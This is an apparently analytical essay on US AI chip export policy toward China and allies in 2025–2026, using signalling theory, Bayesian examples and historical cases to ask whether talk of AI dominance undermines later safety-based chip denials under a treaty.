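The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that someone will divert them. The bureau says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider punishing them with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. None of these countries helped write the rule. American companies had little say either, because the Commerce Department skipped the usual public comment period (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The department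 is taking comments now that the rule is in force.

The bureau released the rule on 15 November, one day before the Commerce Department designated its first export packages. The Indonesian government could therefore learn, almost at the same time, that Washington had 33 AI packages to offer and that Indonesian companies would need permission to buy the chips. American companies building data centres in Indonesia don't need permission if they file reports. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent smuggling, because American officials can supervise American firms more easily. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, and foreign governments can't tell how much that influenced the officials who wrote the rule.

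The rule formally repeals the Biden-era framework that Kratsios had mocked in New Delhi for putting countries like India in a second tier. It also gives a new group of five countries worse access than their neighbours. The new list is much shorter than the old one and doesn't include India, but the countries on it have less reason to believe that the tiers are gone.

The list of risky destinations responds to a real problem, the diversion of chips. Johnson describes reports that a Chinese company, Megaspeed, was involved in $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China. Any treaty that denied chips to non-parties would face the same problem and would probably need a similar list.

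### Chips for China

Policy towards China has changed direction several times since 2022:

| Date | American decision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines for China | In force, after several amendments |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licence requirements worldwide | Never enforced; formally repealed in November 2026 |
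| April 2025 | Licence requirement that stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 | Reversed in July 2025 |
| August 2025 | 15% share of H20 revenue for the government | Overtaken in practice by the terms for the H200 |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the more powerful H200, at a 25% charge | Licences exist, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| July 2026 | Three export control measures added to the annual defence bill | Bill still before Congress in mid-October |
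| November 2026 | Rule on remote access and the five extra countries | In force; comments open until January 2027 |

The October 2022 export controls capped the performance of the chips that Chinese companies could buy. American chips kept improving, so the gap would widen every year, as Sullivan had wanted. Rhodium Group calls this "freeze-in-place". After Washington tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within them. The H20 had much less raw computing power, so it was poorly suited to training large models, but its memory made it good at inference, which means running models after training.

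On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. On the same day the administration raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, shortly after China put controls on seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences.

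Officials then said, for the first time, that the ban had been a negotiating tool all along. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the United States had yielded on the ban in return for rare earth magnets. This contradicted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had told the Senate that the United States would not trade chips for rare earths. The ban may have begun as a security measure that officials later found another use for, but that hardly matters for a future treaty, because the commerce secretary has publicly described a chip restriction as something to trade.

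In August 2025, Trump announced that the US chipmakers Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials had not yet published a rule for collecting the money.

The H200, which Trump agreed to allow in December 2025, is a much more powerful chip. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100, has more memory and is good for training. The government's cut also rose to 25%. The government collects it as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the tariff and dates the formal change in licensing to January 2026. Since then officials have considered each H200 application individually, subject to security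 conditions.

The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Officials approved only about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship, but staff may have had limited room to object. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed them to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

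Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the House committee that released the figures had records marked "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but in November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Those chips have more than seven times the computing capacity that Cottier and Bye estimated for the Horinger data center, and roughly half that of Colossus 2.

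Congress, by contrast, has been moving to tighten export controls. In July 2026 lawmakers put three measures on chip exports to China into the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers verify that their products stay where their licences require, which would be very useful to treaty inspectors. The MATCH Act would push allies to match American controls on chipmaking machines. Senator Jim Banks got the third measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's bill, according to *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (WBIW, 2026). As first introduced in the House, it would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, as it can with arms sales.

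In mid-October, the defence bill still had two versions, one from the full House and one from a Senate committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The final law could leave out any of the three measures.

### Why sell, and why not

In 2025, Lutnick gave the plainest reason for selling chips to China when he said he wanted to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack". Chinese companies that write their software for Nvidia's chips have less reason to buy Huawei's. Huawei then earns less at home and has less to spend on competing abroad. Rhodium Group calls this policy a "sliding scale" because the United States would permit sales of better chips as Huawei's improved. It is close to the policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan declared inadequate in 2022.

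Rhodium Group doubted that this would work, because China's leaders regard dependence on American technology as a danger to the state and wouldn't give up on Huawei in return for cheap access. The sliding scale would even reward them for supporting Huawei, since every improvement in its chips would force Washington to permit a better Nvidia chip. The chips in Hong Kong suggest that Rhodium Group was right about China's leaders.

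The main objection in Congress was that the sales would help the Chinese military. Seven Democratic senators made this case to Lutnick in a December 2025 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They pointed out that Trump had announced the H200 decision hours after the Justice Department revealed that it had broken up a network smuggling the same chips into China. Justice officials had called the chips "building blocks of AI superiority". The senators also worried that American universities and start-ups would run short of chips, and that Huang had won the decision through personal access to Trump. They asked which laws allowed the 25% charge.

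They also asked how the decision would affect allies' ability to coordinate and maintain export controls of their own. The question is awkward for the administration because it had threatened, in the Action Plan, allies that sold China what American companies couldn't, and five months later the president let an American company sell China one of the goods in dispute. A Dutch minister who had stopped ASML from selling its best machines to China could reasonably feel foolish.

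The senators and the administration both wanted the United States to stay ahead, but they disagreed about whether selling chips would help or hurt. The senators asked whether H200s could assist in developing biological weapons and cyberattacks, dangers that also worry many AI safety researchers. Neither side discussed whether an American company might build something dangerous with the same chips.

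### Could a later refusal pass as a safety rule?

If Washington refused a Chinese cloud company's order for 50,000 chips because China had not joined a treaty, the company could ask why the same chips were safe to sell in 2026 at a 25% charge.

An American official could answer that the danger had grown. Models have quickly become much more capable, and governments often tighten rules when they learn that a product is more dangerous than they thought. This is a decent answer if the United States has just imposed strict limits on its own companies, but otherwise it would look like an excuse.

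The official couldn't easily claim that the H200s were harmless by the treaty's standards. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires inspection above a level that 16 H200s are enough to reach. Under the draft, the 2026 sales would have been an enormous breach, and the 25% charge did nothing to reduce the risk.

A better defence is that legitimate controls often mix security with commerce. Countries that export nuclear reactors make money from them and still refuse buyers who won't accept inspections. The Bureau of Industry and Security openly has both motives. Its description of its job, printed under *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), includes an effective system for "export control and treaty compliance" and continued American "technology leadership". So a refusal can be legitimate even if an American company or the Treasury also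 had an interest in the trade.

The nuclear comparison has limits. Buyers of reactors generally know in advance which inspections they must accept, an international agency carries them out, and buyers can't pay more to avoid them. The exporters have bent this rule for political reasons, most famously in 2008, when they exempted India after American lobbying, and the system survived. The H20 decisions followed no comparable rule. Washington stopped sales in the middle of a tariff fight and allowed them three months later without any change in how Chinese companies would use the chips. The H200 decision was closer to a rule, since it came with security conditions as well as the 25% charge.

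The sales also count against the Chinese accusation of containment. A government determined to hold China back wouldn't have approved the sale of 879,000 AI chips to it in six months. The sales would also make a US promise to let treaty members buy chips more believable, because Beijing would know that an American president had been willing to sell them before, over the objections of Congress.

The controls on chipmaking machines are better evidence for containment. Rhodium Group distinguishes them from controls Washington has used for bargaining, and calls them "foundational" because they are meant to hold back China's own chip production. In 2025 Rhodium expected the administration to keep them even while easing chip sales. Selling the chips but withholding the machines keeps China a customer, which is what Lutnick said he wanted. This approach would be poorly suited to preventing an AI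 disaster in the near future, because companies can train models on the chips immediately, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

Scher and colleagues are also stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips, reasonably, because a country with its own supply of chips can leave a treaty whenever it likes. But under their draft, the chips go to declared sites where foreign inspectors can monitor them, whereas Tencent's H200s would go to the company itself rather than to such a site.

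The frequent reversals may do more harm than the sales. Between April and December 2025 the administration stopped sales of one chip, allowed them again, asked for 15% of the revenue and then approved sales of a much better chip for 25%. A country that gave up its own AI projects in return for American chips would need the supply to last for decades. The AI OVERWATCH Act could make policy steadier by taking some of the decision away from the president. But it could also let Congress block a sale to China after China had joined a treaty and accepted inspectors, and a refusal at that point would confirm that the purpose had been containment.

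## Why might talk of dominance discredit a later safety claim?

Foreign governments can't observe what Washington wants. They can only watch what American officials say and do, and work out which motives would explain it. The argument that talk of dominance would discredit a later safety claim has six steps:

1. The US government announces that it wants global dominance in AI.
2. Other governments take this as evidence of its aims, because a government that cared mainly about safety would be less likely to say it.
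3. Some years later, the United States joins a treaty, refuses to sell AI chips to a non-party and gives safety as the reason.
4. A government that wanted dominance would also refuse to sell the chips, and would also say that the reason was safety.
5. The refusal and the explanation therefore don't help anyone tell the two motives apart, so other governments fall back on what they believed before.
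6. Their earlier beliefs reflect the announcement in step 1, so they conclude that the refusal is containment.

Step 4 is hard to dispute when the non-party is a rival. Step 2 is much more doubtful, because politicians say things for many reasons. Washington could also avoid the argument's conclusion by doing something that a government seeking dominance would not do.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that has no direct effect on the speaker's interests, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't. The sender makes a statement, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in.

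An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose American scientists know how dangerous a new kind of AI is on a scale from 0 to 100. Chinese officials consider every value equally likely and want to restrict their own companies exactly as much as the danger warrants. The US government wants those restrictions to be 10 points tighter. If the Americans named an exact figure, they would be tempted to add 10 to the true one, and the Chinese officials, knowing this, wouldn't believe them.

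The Americans can credibly report only whether the danger is above or below 30. The Chinese would respond to "below" with restrictions of 15 and to "above" with restrictions of 65, the middle of each range. If the danger is exactly 30, the Americans want restrictions of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. At any lower level of danger they prefer 15, and at any higher level they prefer 65, so they have no reason to lie. But if the Americans wanted restrictions 25 or more points tighter than the Chinese did, nothing they said about the danger would be credible.

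According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but talk is useless when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives the example of a job applicant who claims a lot of flying experience. An employer has some reason to believe the claim if the job is to fly a plane, because an applicant who lied might crash it.

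A safety claim that accompanies chip denial falls between these extremes. The United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but the United States would also gain militarily and commercially if a false alarm led China to slow down. Beijing would therefore have reason to discount the claim even if no American official had ever mentioned dominance, and the record of such talk gives it more reason to do so.

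### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that a government with the opposite aim would lose too much by imitating. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that the public at home will punish them for breaking.

An expensive act reassures others only if it is harder for a government with a bad motive than for one with a good motive. A huge data centre costs tens of billions of dollars, but a government seeking dominance would gladly pay for one. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) applied this idea to states that want to reassure each other, and he developed it in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He found that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than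 untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

A verified limit on American training runs could be such a risk. Only a government worried about losing control of AI would get what it wanted in return, which is a slower and safer race. If American companies promised to respect a limit but nobody could check, the promise would again be something an insincere government could also offer.

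### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are also invented. Nobody has measured how often governments with different motives talk of dominance.

Suppose that 100 governments are mainly concerned with safety and another 100 want dominance. An observer who meets one at random has a 50% chance of meeting a safety-minded one. If 40 of the safety-minded governments and 90 of the dominance-seekers talk of dominance, then only 40 of the 130 governments that talk this way are safety-minded. Hearing such talk therefore lowers the probability of a safety motive from 50% to about 31%.

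This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The observer multiplies the odds by the ratio of how likely each kind of government was to produce the evidence:

odds of a safety motive afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if safety-minded ÷ chance if dominance-seeking)

Here the odds go from 1 to 40/90, or about 0.44, which is the same as 31%.

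The government then denies chips to a rival outside its treaty. If all 130 governments would do this, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 31%. Saying the denial is for safety doesn't change the probability either, if all 130 would say so. In this example, the denial leaves the government's reputation as it was after the earlier talk damaged it.

Finally, suppose the government accepts a limit on its own AI, and foreign inspectors confirm that it is complying. If 60% of safety-minded governments would do this, and 10% of dominance-seekers, that leaves 24 safety-minded governments and 9 dominance-seekers. The probability of a safety motive rises to 24 in 33, or about 73%.

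The table adds two variations. In one, nearly every government talks of dominance. In the other, the observer is suspicious from the beginning.

| Probability of a safety motive | Basic example | Nearly all governments talk of dominance (80% and 90%) | Suspicious observer (starts at 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| After talk of dominance | 31% | 47% | 10% |
| After chip denial | 31% | 47% | 10% |
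| After a verified limit | 73% | 84% | 40% |

The suspicious observer gives the same evidence the same weight but still concludes that dominance is the likelier motive. A Chinese planner could rationally reach that conclusion, so Washington would need to offer more than one costly signal.

The sixfold ratio is too high for some limits. A country far ahead might sign MIRI's draft treaty to preserve its lead, since members could keep their existing models. If safety-minded governments were only twice as likely as dominance-seekers to accept such a limit, the basic example would end at 47% instead of 73%. Accepting a limit that cut into the American lead would be more convincing evidence of concern for safety, but that limit would also be harder to get through the Senate.

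### Talking to voters

The first variation in the table represents the main objection to the argument. American politicians talk mostly to American voters, who like to hear that their country will win. If domestic politics leads 80% of safety-minded governments and 90% of dominance-seeking ones to talk of dominance, hearing such talk lowers the probability of a safety motive only from 50% to 47%. The talk is then almost no evidence of motive, and step 2 fails.

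There is decent evidence for this objection. The Biden administration, which issued an executive order on AI safety, also wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in chips. Trump's officials talk about "dominance" in energy as well. A foreign ministry would be wrong to count every use of the word as new evidence, because officials who repeat the president's slogan aren't providing independent evidence. Applying the 40% and 90% figures to three statements would lower the probability of a safety motive to 8%, but only if the statements were independent.

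The objection that dominance talk is meant for voters applies less well to speeches that American officials gave abroad. Vance in Paris and Kratsios in New Delhi were addressing foreign governments, and they dismissed safety concerns as well as praising American leadership. A government that cared about safety but had to flatter voters could have left out the dismissals.

The calculation also assumes that the government is a single actor whose motive doesn't change. A president elected in 2028 might have different aims, and foreign governments would then have reason to give the statements of 2025 less weight. But they would also have to discount that president's good behaviour when judging the next president, which would hurt the prospects for a treaty.

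### When hostile words are informative

Trager offers a reason to take hostile statements seriously even when they are only words. In the autumn of 1876, Russia privately asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered that it couldn't guarantee its neutrality, and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. The warning wasn't public and Germany moved no troops, but the Russians believed it. According to one of their diplomats, they abandoned the idea of declaring war on Austria because of Bismarck's warning.

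Trager attributes this to the risk that Russia would respond by allying with France, Germany's bitter enemy since their war six years earlier. A German government that cared little about Austria wouldn't have run that risk, so the Russians could infer that this one cared a great deal.

In his formal model, one state first makes a threat or keeps quiet. The other then decides whether to defy it and whether to prepare for conflict, for example by building weapons. Finally, each decides whether to go to war. Making a threat does not directly harm the state that makes it, but it may lead the other state to prepare, which leaves the threatening state worse off even if it later backs down. States that don't care much about the issue therefore keep quiet, so a threat is evidence that the state making it does care.

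Talk of AI dominance has a similar risk, because it gives China a reason to spend more on its own chips and other countries a reason to look for a second supplier. If American officials expected this and used the word anyway, foreigners could reasonably infer that they meant it. That inference fails if the officials were thinking about voters and never considered the reaction abroad. Trager was also modelling threats over a particular dispute, and a boast about winning in AI is much vaguer than Bismarck's message.

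Another of his results supports the opposite conclusion. A very determined state sometimes hides its determination, because revealing it would give its opponent time to prepare. By that logic, a government with a serious plan to dominate the world through AI should talk publicly about partnership and shared prosperity, and use the word "dominance" only in private. This is a good reason to doubt the 90% figure for dominance-seekers in the basic example. If they talked of dominance no more often than safety-minded governments, observers could not use such talk to tell the two apart.

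Trager's mechanism helps explain why foreigners might believe the talk of dominance and doubt later claims about safety. A government without hostile aims has some reason to avoid hostile statements, because they may provoke a reaction that hurts it. But a government with hostile aims would like others to relax, so it has reason to make reassuring statements. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, found that in many situations, letting two countries talk before they act doesn't enable them to cooperate.

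### How suspicion feeds on itself

In these models, a state has a motive and others try to discover it. But their suspicion can also change what the state does. Trager mentions the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1970 proposal that if one state professes hostility towards another, the other's reaction may make it worthwhile for the first to take hostile measures it hadn't planned.

Suppose an American president talks of dominance only to please voters. Chinese officials take it literally and invest heavily in domestic chip factories. American officials see a rival preparing to do without the United States and tighten controls on chipmaking machines, which confirms the Chinese officials' original fear. The United States is now really trying to hold China back, although nobody in Washington originally intended to.

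In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds on itself in this way. One type arises from the security dilemma, in which a state's measures to protect itself also threaten others. He complains that Jervis, whose 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* is the classic work on the subject, never spelled out what a spiral consists of.

Jervis contrasted the spiral with deterrence. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present these as two models of how wars start, in both of which a government wrongly expects its policy to make the other side comply. In the spiral model, the government is too harsh with a rival that is mainly afraid, while in the deterrence model it is too soft with an aggressive one. The models imply opposite policies, and choosing the wrong one makes things worse. An American official who thinks China is aggressive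 will see denying it chips as prudent and expect the policy to work. But if China is mainly afraid, the policy will make it try harder to catch up, and the official will probably take that as proof of aggression.

### What leaders pay attention to

All of this assumes that governments weigh evidence sensibly. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how they actually weigh it. She examined British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Carter and second Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. Her 2014 book, *Knowing the Adversary*, covers the same three cases.

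She compared three explanations. If the theory of costly signals is right, governments watch for actions that require sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or signing a binding arms treaty. If realist theory is right, they watch the size of the rival's armed forces. Her own explanation, selective attention, is that political leaders rely on their existing beliefs and vivid personal experience, while intelligence services rely on whatever they are best at measuring.

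The documents fit her explanation best. After four summits with Mikhail Gorbachev, Reagan repeatedly cited his good impression of the man as a reason to believe that Soviet aims had changed. He was also impressed when people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev began to receive permission to leave the Soviet Union. Soviet actions that required sacrifice mattered to him as well, especially the withdrawal from Afghanistan. But his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, insisted in 1990 that neither the withdrawal nor the treaty removing medium-range missiles meant the Soviets had given up their "long-term aggressive designs".

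Neville Chamberlain's case is a warning against trusting personal impressions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote that this was a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Several of his ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Chamberlain changed his mind only in March 1939, when Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia.

American intelligence estimates of Soviet intentions, by contrast, relied mainly on Soviet military strength, and the British Chiefs of Staff judged the likelihood of war from how fast Germany was rearming. Yarhi-Milo noticed that the American analysts' reasoning was sometimes circular. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates.

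If Chinese institutions behave similarly, American rhetoric could matter more than the theory of cheap talk suggests. A leader who already distrusts Washington will remember "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" because the phrase is much more vivid than a licensing rule. A friendly summit could also do more good than the theory predicts. Chinese intelligence analysts, however, would probably count American data centres, so a treaty that left the largest ones running might not reassure them, whatever the president had told China's leader.

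That condition is far from certain. All three of Yarhi-Milo's cases concern Western democracies judging dictatorships, because she couldn't get adequate records from the other side. She also didn't try to establish whether the leaders judged correctly, so her findings show only which evidence persuades people.

Experimental evidence on costly signals is mixed. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in a laboratory and found that costly signals built trust as he had predicted, but laboratory subjects don't have decades of rivalry behind them. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) argue in *The Price of Peace* that a costly signal's effect depends on who receives it, because people tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't.

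In the survey experiment reported in *Quick on the Draw*, a representative sample of Americans judged how credible another state's military moves were. Mobilising a small part of an army was enough to convince them that the state was hostile, but withdrawing even a large part didn't convince them that it wanted to conciliate. If Chinese or Brazilian readers had the same bias, a few sentences about dominance could do damage that a substantial American concession wouldn't undo. However, the experiment dealt with Americans and troops, and an export rule is a less obvious threat than an army at the border. Much better evidence would come from surveying people in the affected countries, varying the reason given for denying chips and asking what they thought the motive was.

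### Approval by an independent body

Washington could also let someone else judge whether a refusal to sell chips was justified. In *Coercion Through IOs*, Thompson (2006) argues that powerful states often seek approval from international organisations before using force, even when they could act alone, because other countries learn something from the approval that they couldn't learn from the powerful state itself.

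When a state goes through an organisation like the United Nations Security Council, foreign leaders learn about its intentions. The process limits what the state can do, forces it to bargain, delays it and exposes its conduct to scrutiny. A state with modest aims can accept all this, but one that hopes to dominate a region would be less willing to. Foreign publics, who know less about the dispute, learn whether the state's policy is reasonable. In a January 2003 poll, two thirds of Canadians said that if the United Nations and the Bush administration disagreed about Iraq's weapons, they would believe the United Nations.

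This only works if the organisation is neutral, which for Thompson means that its members have diverse interests and are representative of the wider world. Approval from a coalition of like-minded countries is not very informative, because they would have agreed anyway. The Security Council has fifteen members from different regions, and needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member to approve a measure.

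Thompson's main case is the Gulf War of 1990–91. The United States got twelve Security Council resolutions against Iraq, the last of which authorised force, and almost forty countries contributed personnel. American leaders wanted political support more than military help, and one official admitted that the effort "did not flow from lofty principles". The case fits his theory, but Iraq had just invaded and annexed Kuwait, so many governments had good reasons to oppose Iraq whatever the Security Council did.

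Thompson studied only military force, although he thinks the argument extends in theory to economic pressure. Applied to chips, the argument counts against the Action Plan's preference for working with "like-minded nations" and smaller groups of countries. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed that China was too dangerous to supply, Brazil would learn very little about whether they were right.

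The Security Council wouldn't be much use here either, because China could veto any measure against itself. A more suitable body would include countries that want good relations with both powers, and would let no single country block a decision. It would also have to be able to tell Washington that a refusal to sell was unjustified and the sale should go ahead. A government that used safety as a cover for dominance would be reluctant to accept that possibility, so accepting it would itself be some evidence that the safety concern was sincere.

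Even then, the signal would show the intentions of the government that sent it and might not bind the next one. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes two ways institutions can influence states: by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. Thompson thinks institutions are generally poor at holding powerful states to a commitment, and cites the American decision to bypass the United Nations before invading Iraq in 2003. A country deciding whether to give up its own AI projects would need to know both what Washington wanted now and what it would do in ten years.

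The council in MIRI's draft treaty would pass Thompson's test for some audiences but not others. If the United States and China both approved a restriction, outsiders would have strong evidence that it wasn't an American scheme to contain China. A Brazilian or Indian government that couldn't buy chips would find that approval much less reassuring, since the United States and China would both gain by keeping other countries behind them.

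## Have American statements changed what China does?

If American talk of dominance has made China harder to deal with, Chinese policy should have changed visibly after January 2025, when AI dominance became an official US aim. Chinese leaders rarely explain their decisions in public, so the evidence comes from diplomatic texts, unnamed officials and the chips that Beijing has let companies buy. This evidence suggests that one American remark may have hastened one decision that China was already moving toward.

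### China's official position

China set out its view of international AI rules in October 2023, fifteen months before Trump's executive order. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes both "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

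The ministry didn't name the United States, but the target was fairly obvious. International Business Times noted that the Commerce Department had announced new limits on AI chips for China the day before. Chinese diplomats must have drafted most of the text earlier, so it can't have been a reply to those limits, but it could have been a reply to the first American controls, which were already a year old.

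A Chinese negotiator could quote the initiative in favour of a treaty or against one. A treaty that denied chips to outsiders would be hard to reconcile with equal rights to develop AI. But the word "unilateral" wouldn't cover a rule that many states had agreed on, and in the same document the ministry wanted AI to remain under human control and supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern it.

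China published its next major statement, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race. The *Action Plan* is surprisingly mild. It does not mention monopolies, exclusive groups or coercion, though it does call for efforts to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Much of it concerns data centres, open-source software and help for poorer countries. Its section on safety recommends risk assessments, testing and emergency plans. It calls the United Nations the "main channel" for this work and supports the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, which Kratsios later attacked in New Delhi.

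China's official language softened just as America's hardened. This counts against the idea that talk of dominance provoked Beijing, but only weakly, because China was courting other governments at a conference in Shanghai and had nothing to lose by sounding more reasonable than Washington.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the same conference, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, but not the United States. The organisation is outside the United Nations system, although the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony (Caixin Global, 2026). China therefore now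 has its own institution alongside the UN, which it had called the main channel.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). By then the organisation had 38 founding members (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). China was the first of them to ratify, and was still preparing the organisation for full operation. Its announced priorities are cooperation and building AI skills in poorer countries. They include nothing like limits on training or inspections of data centres, so the organisation isn't yet a rival to a safety treaty, though it could become a place for countries to complain about one.

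### Lutnick's remark

The best-documented case of American words affecting Chinese behaviour began with a television interview. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that it would soon resume sales of its H20 chip in China. The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that he wanted to sell the Chinese enough chips that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). He added that China would not get America's best chips, or its second or third best.

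Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* includes more of the interview. Lutnick argued that the Chinese were more than capable of building their own chips, so the United States had to stay one step ahead to keep them as customers.

Three Chinese agencies then acted against the H20, according to Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, told ByteDance, Alibaba and others within a week to stop placing new orders. On 31 July it summoned Nvidia over alleged security problems.
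- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology repeated the message in separate conversations with technology companies.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, asked companies to stop buying Nvidia chips of any kind.

The instructions were "window guidance", informal advice that officials don't publish. Companies still had good reason to follow it because the Cyberspace Administration can impose large fines. Several paused or reduced their orders.

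Most of this account comes from a single Financial Times article from August 2025, which TipRanks attributes to Zijing Wu and Cheng Leng. Two people with knowledge of the regulators' decisions told the newspaper that some senior leaders had found the comments "insulting", and that policymakers had then looked for ways to restrict purchases. The newsletter ARPU reproduces this passage in *The Lutnick Insult*. Many other outlets repeated the story, which makes it look better supported than it is.

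The two sources may well have been right, but Chinese officials who wanted to ban American chips anyway would have been glad to blame an American for the ban. The evidence for the summons is much firmer, since the Cyberspace Administration announced it on its own website and gave security as the reason.

Lutnick also revealed little. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that on the same day and the same channel, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks argued for much the same policy in milder language, saying the United States should take market share from Huawei. If Lutnick's version did more damage, it was probably because it made buying the chips humiliating. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* connects the word "addicted" with the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, when Britain forced China to accept the opium trade and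 took Hong Kong.

Chinese officials didn't all agree about Nvidia, either. TechCentral.ie reports that other ministries welcomed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, when he visited in July, and describes the remark as further justification for regulators who wanted companies to use Chinese chips. That seems the most plausible role for the remark, since an official arguing for the H20 in late July would have had to defend a product that the American commerce secretary had just compared to a drug.

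### Other reasons to refuse the H20

China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years. According to Tom's Hardware, the government had already required Chinese data centres to buy at least half of their AI chips from domestic makers. The planning agency had long pushed for self-reliance, and its request covered everything Nvidia sold, although the American remark was about only one chip. The agency seems to have been taking an opportunity to do what it already wanted, more than reacting to the remark.

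The H20 was also the easiest Nvidia chip for China to give up. It was mainly useful for inference, where chips from Huawei and Cambricon had made progress. According to Notebookcheck, some policymakers wanted to ban foreign chips for inference altogether. That would have been difficult because Chinese factories couldn't make enough replacements and many companies had built their systems around Nvidia's software.

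The Cyberspace Administration suspected that someone could track H20s and turn them off remotely, and cited unnamed American AI experts. Nvidia told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that its chips have no "backdoors" that would allow remote access or control. The suspicion about tracking had some basis in American politics, because members of Congress had already introduced the Chip Security Act, which included location checks. The claim about remote shutdown has much less support.

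This complaint matters more for a treaty than the insult does. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on tracking AI chips, including those that members buy. If Beijing considers location tracking in American chips a threat, negotiators would have to settle who builds the tracking system and who sees its data, even if American officials had spoken politely.

Beijing may also have been bargaining. After the deal on rare earth magnets, Chinese officials knew that Washington would trade chips for other things. By refusing the H20, they could find out at little risk whether a better offer would follow. Some Chinese buyers were already waiting to see whether Washington would permit a weakened version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to Notebookcheck. In December Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 to China. There is no evidence that Chinese leaders planned this, but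 refusing the H20 did not prevent a better offer.

### What Beijing did about later chips

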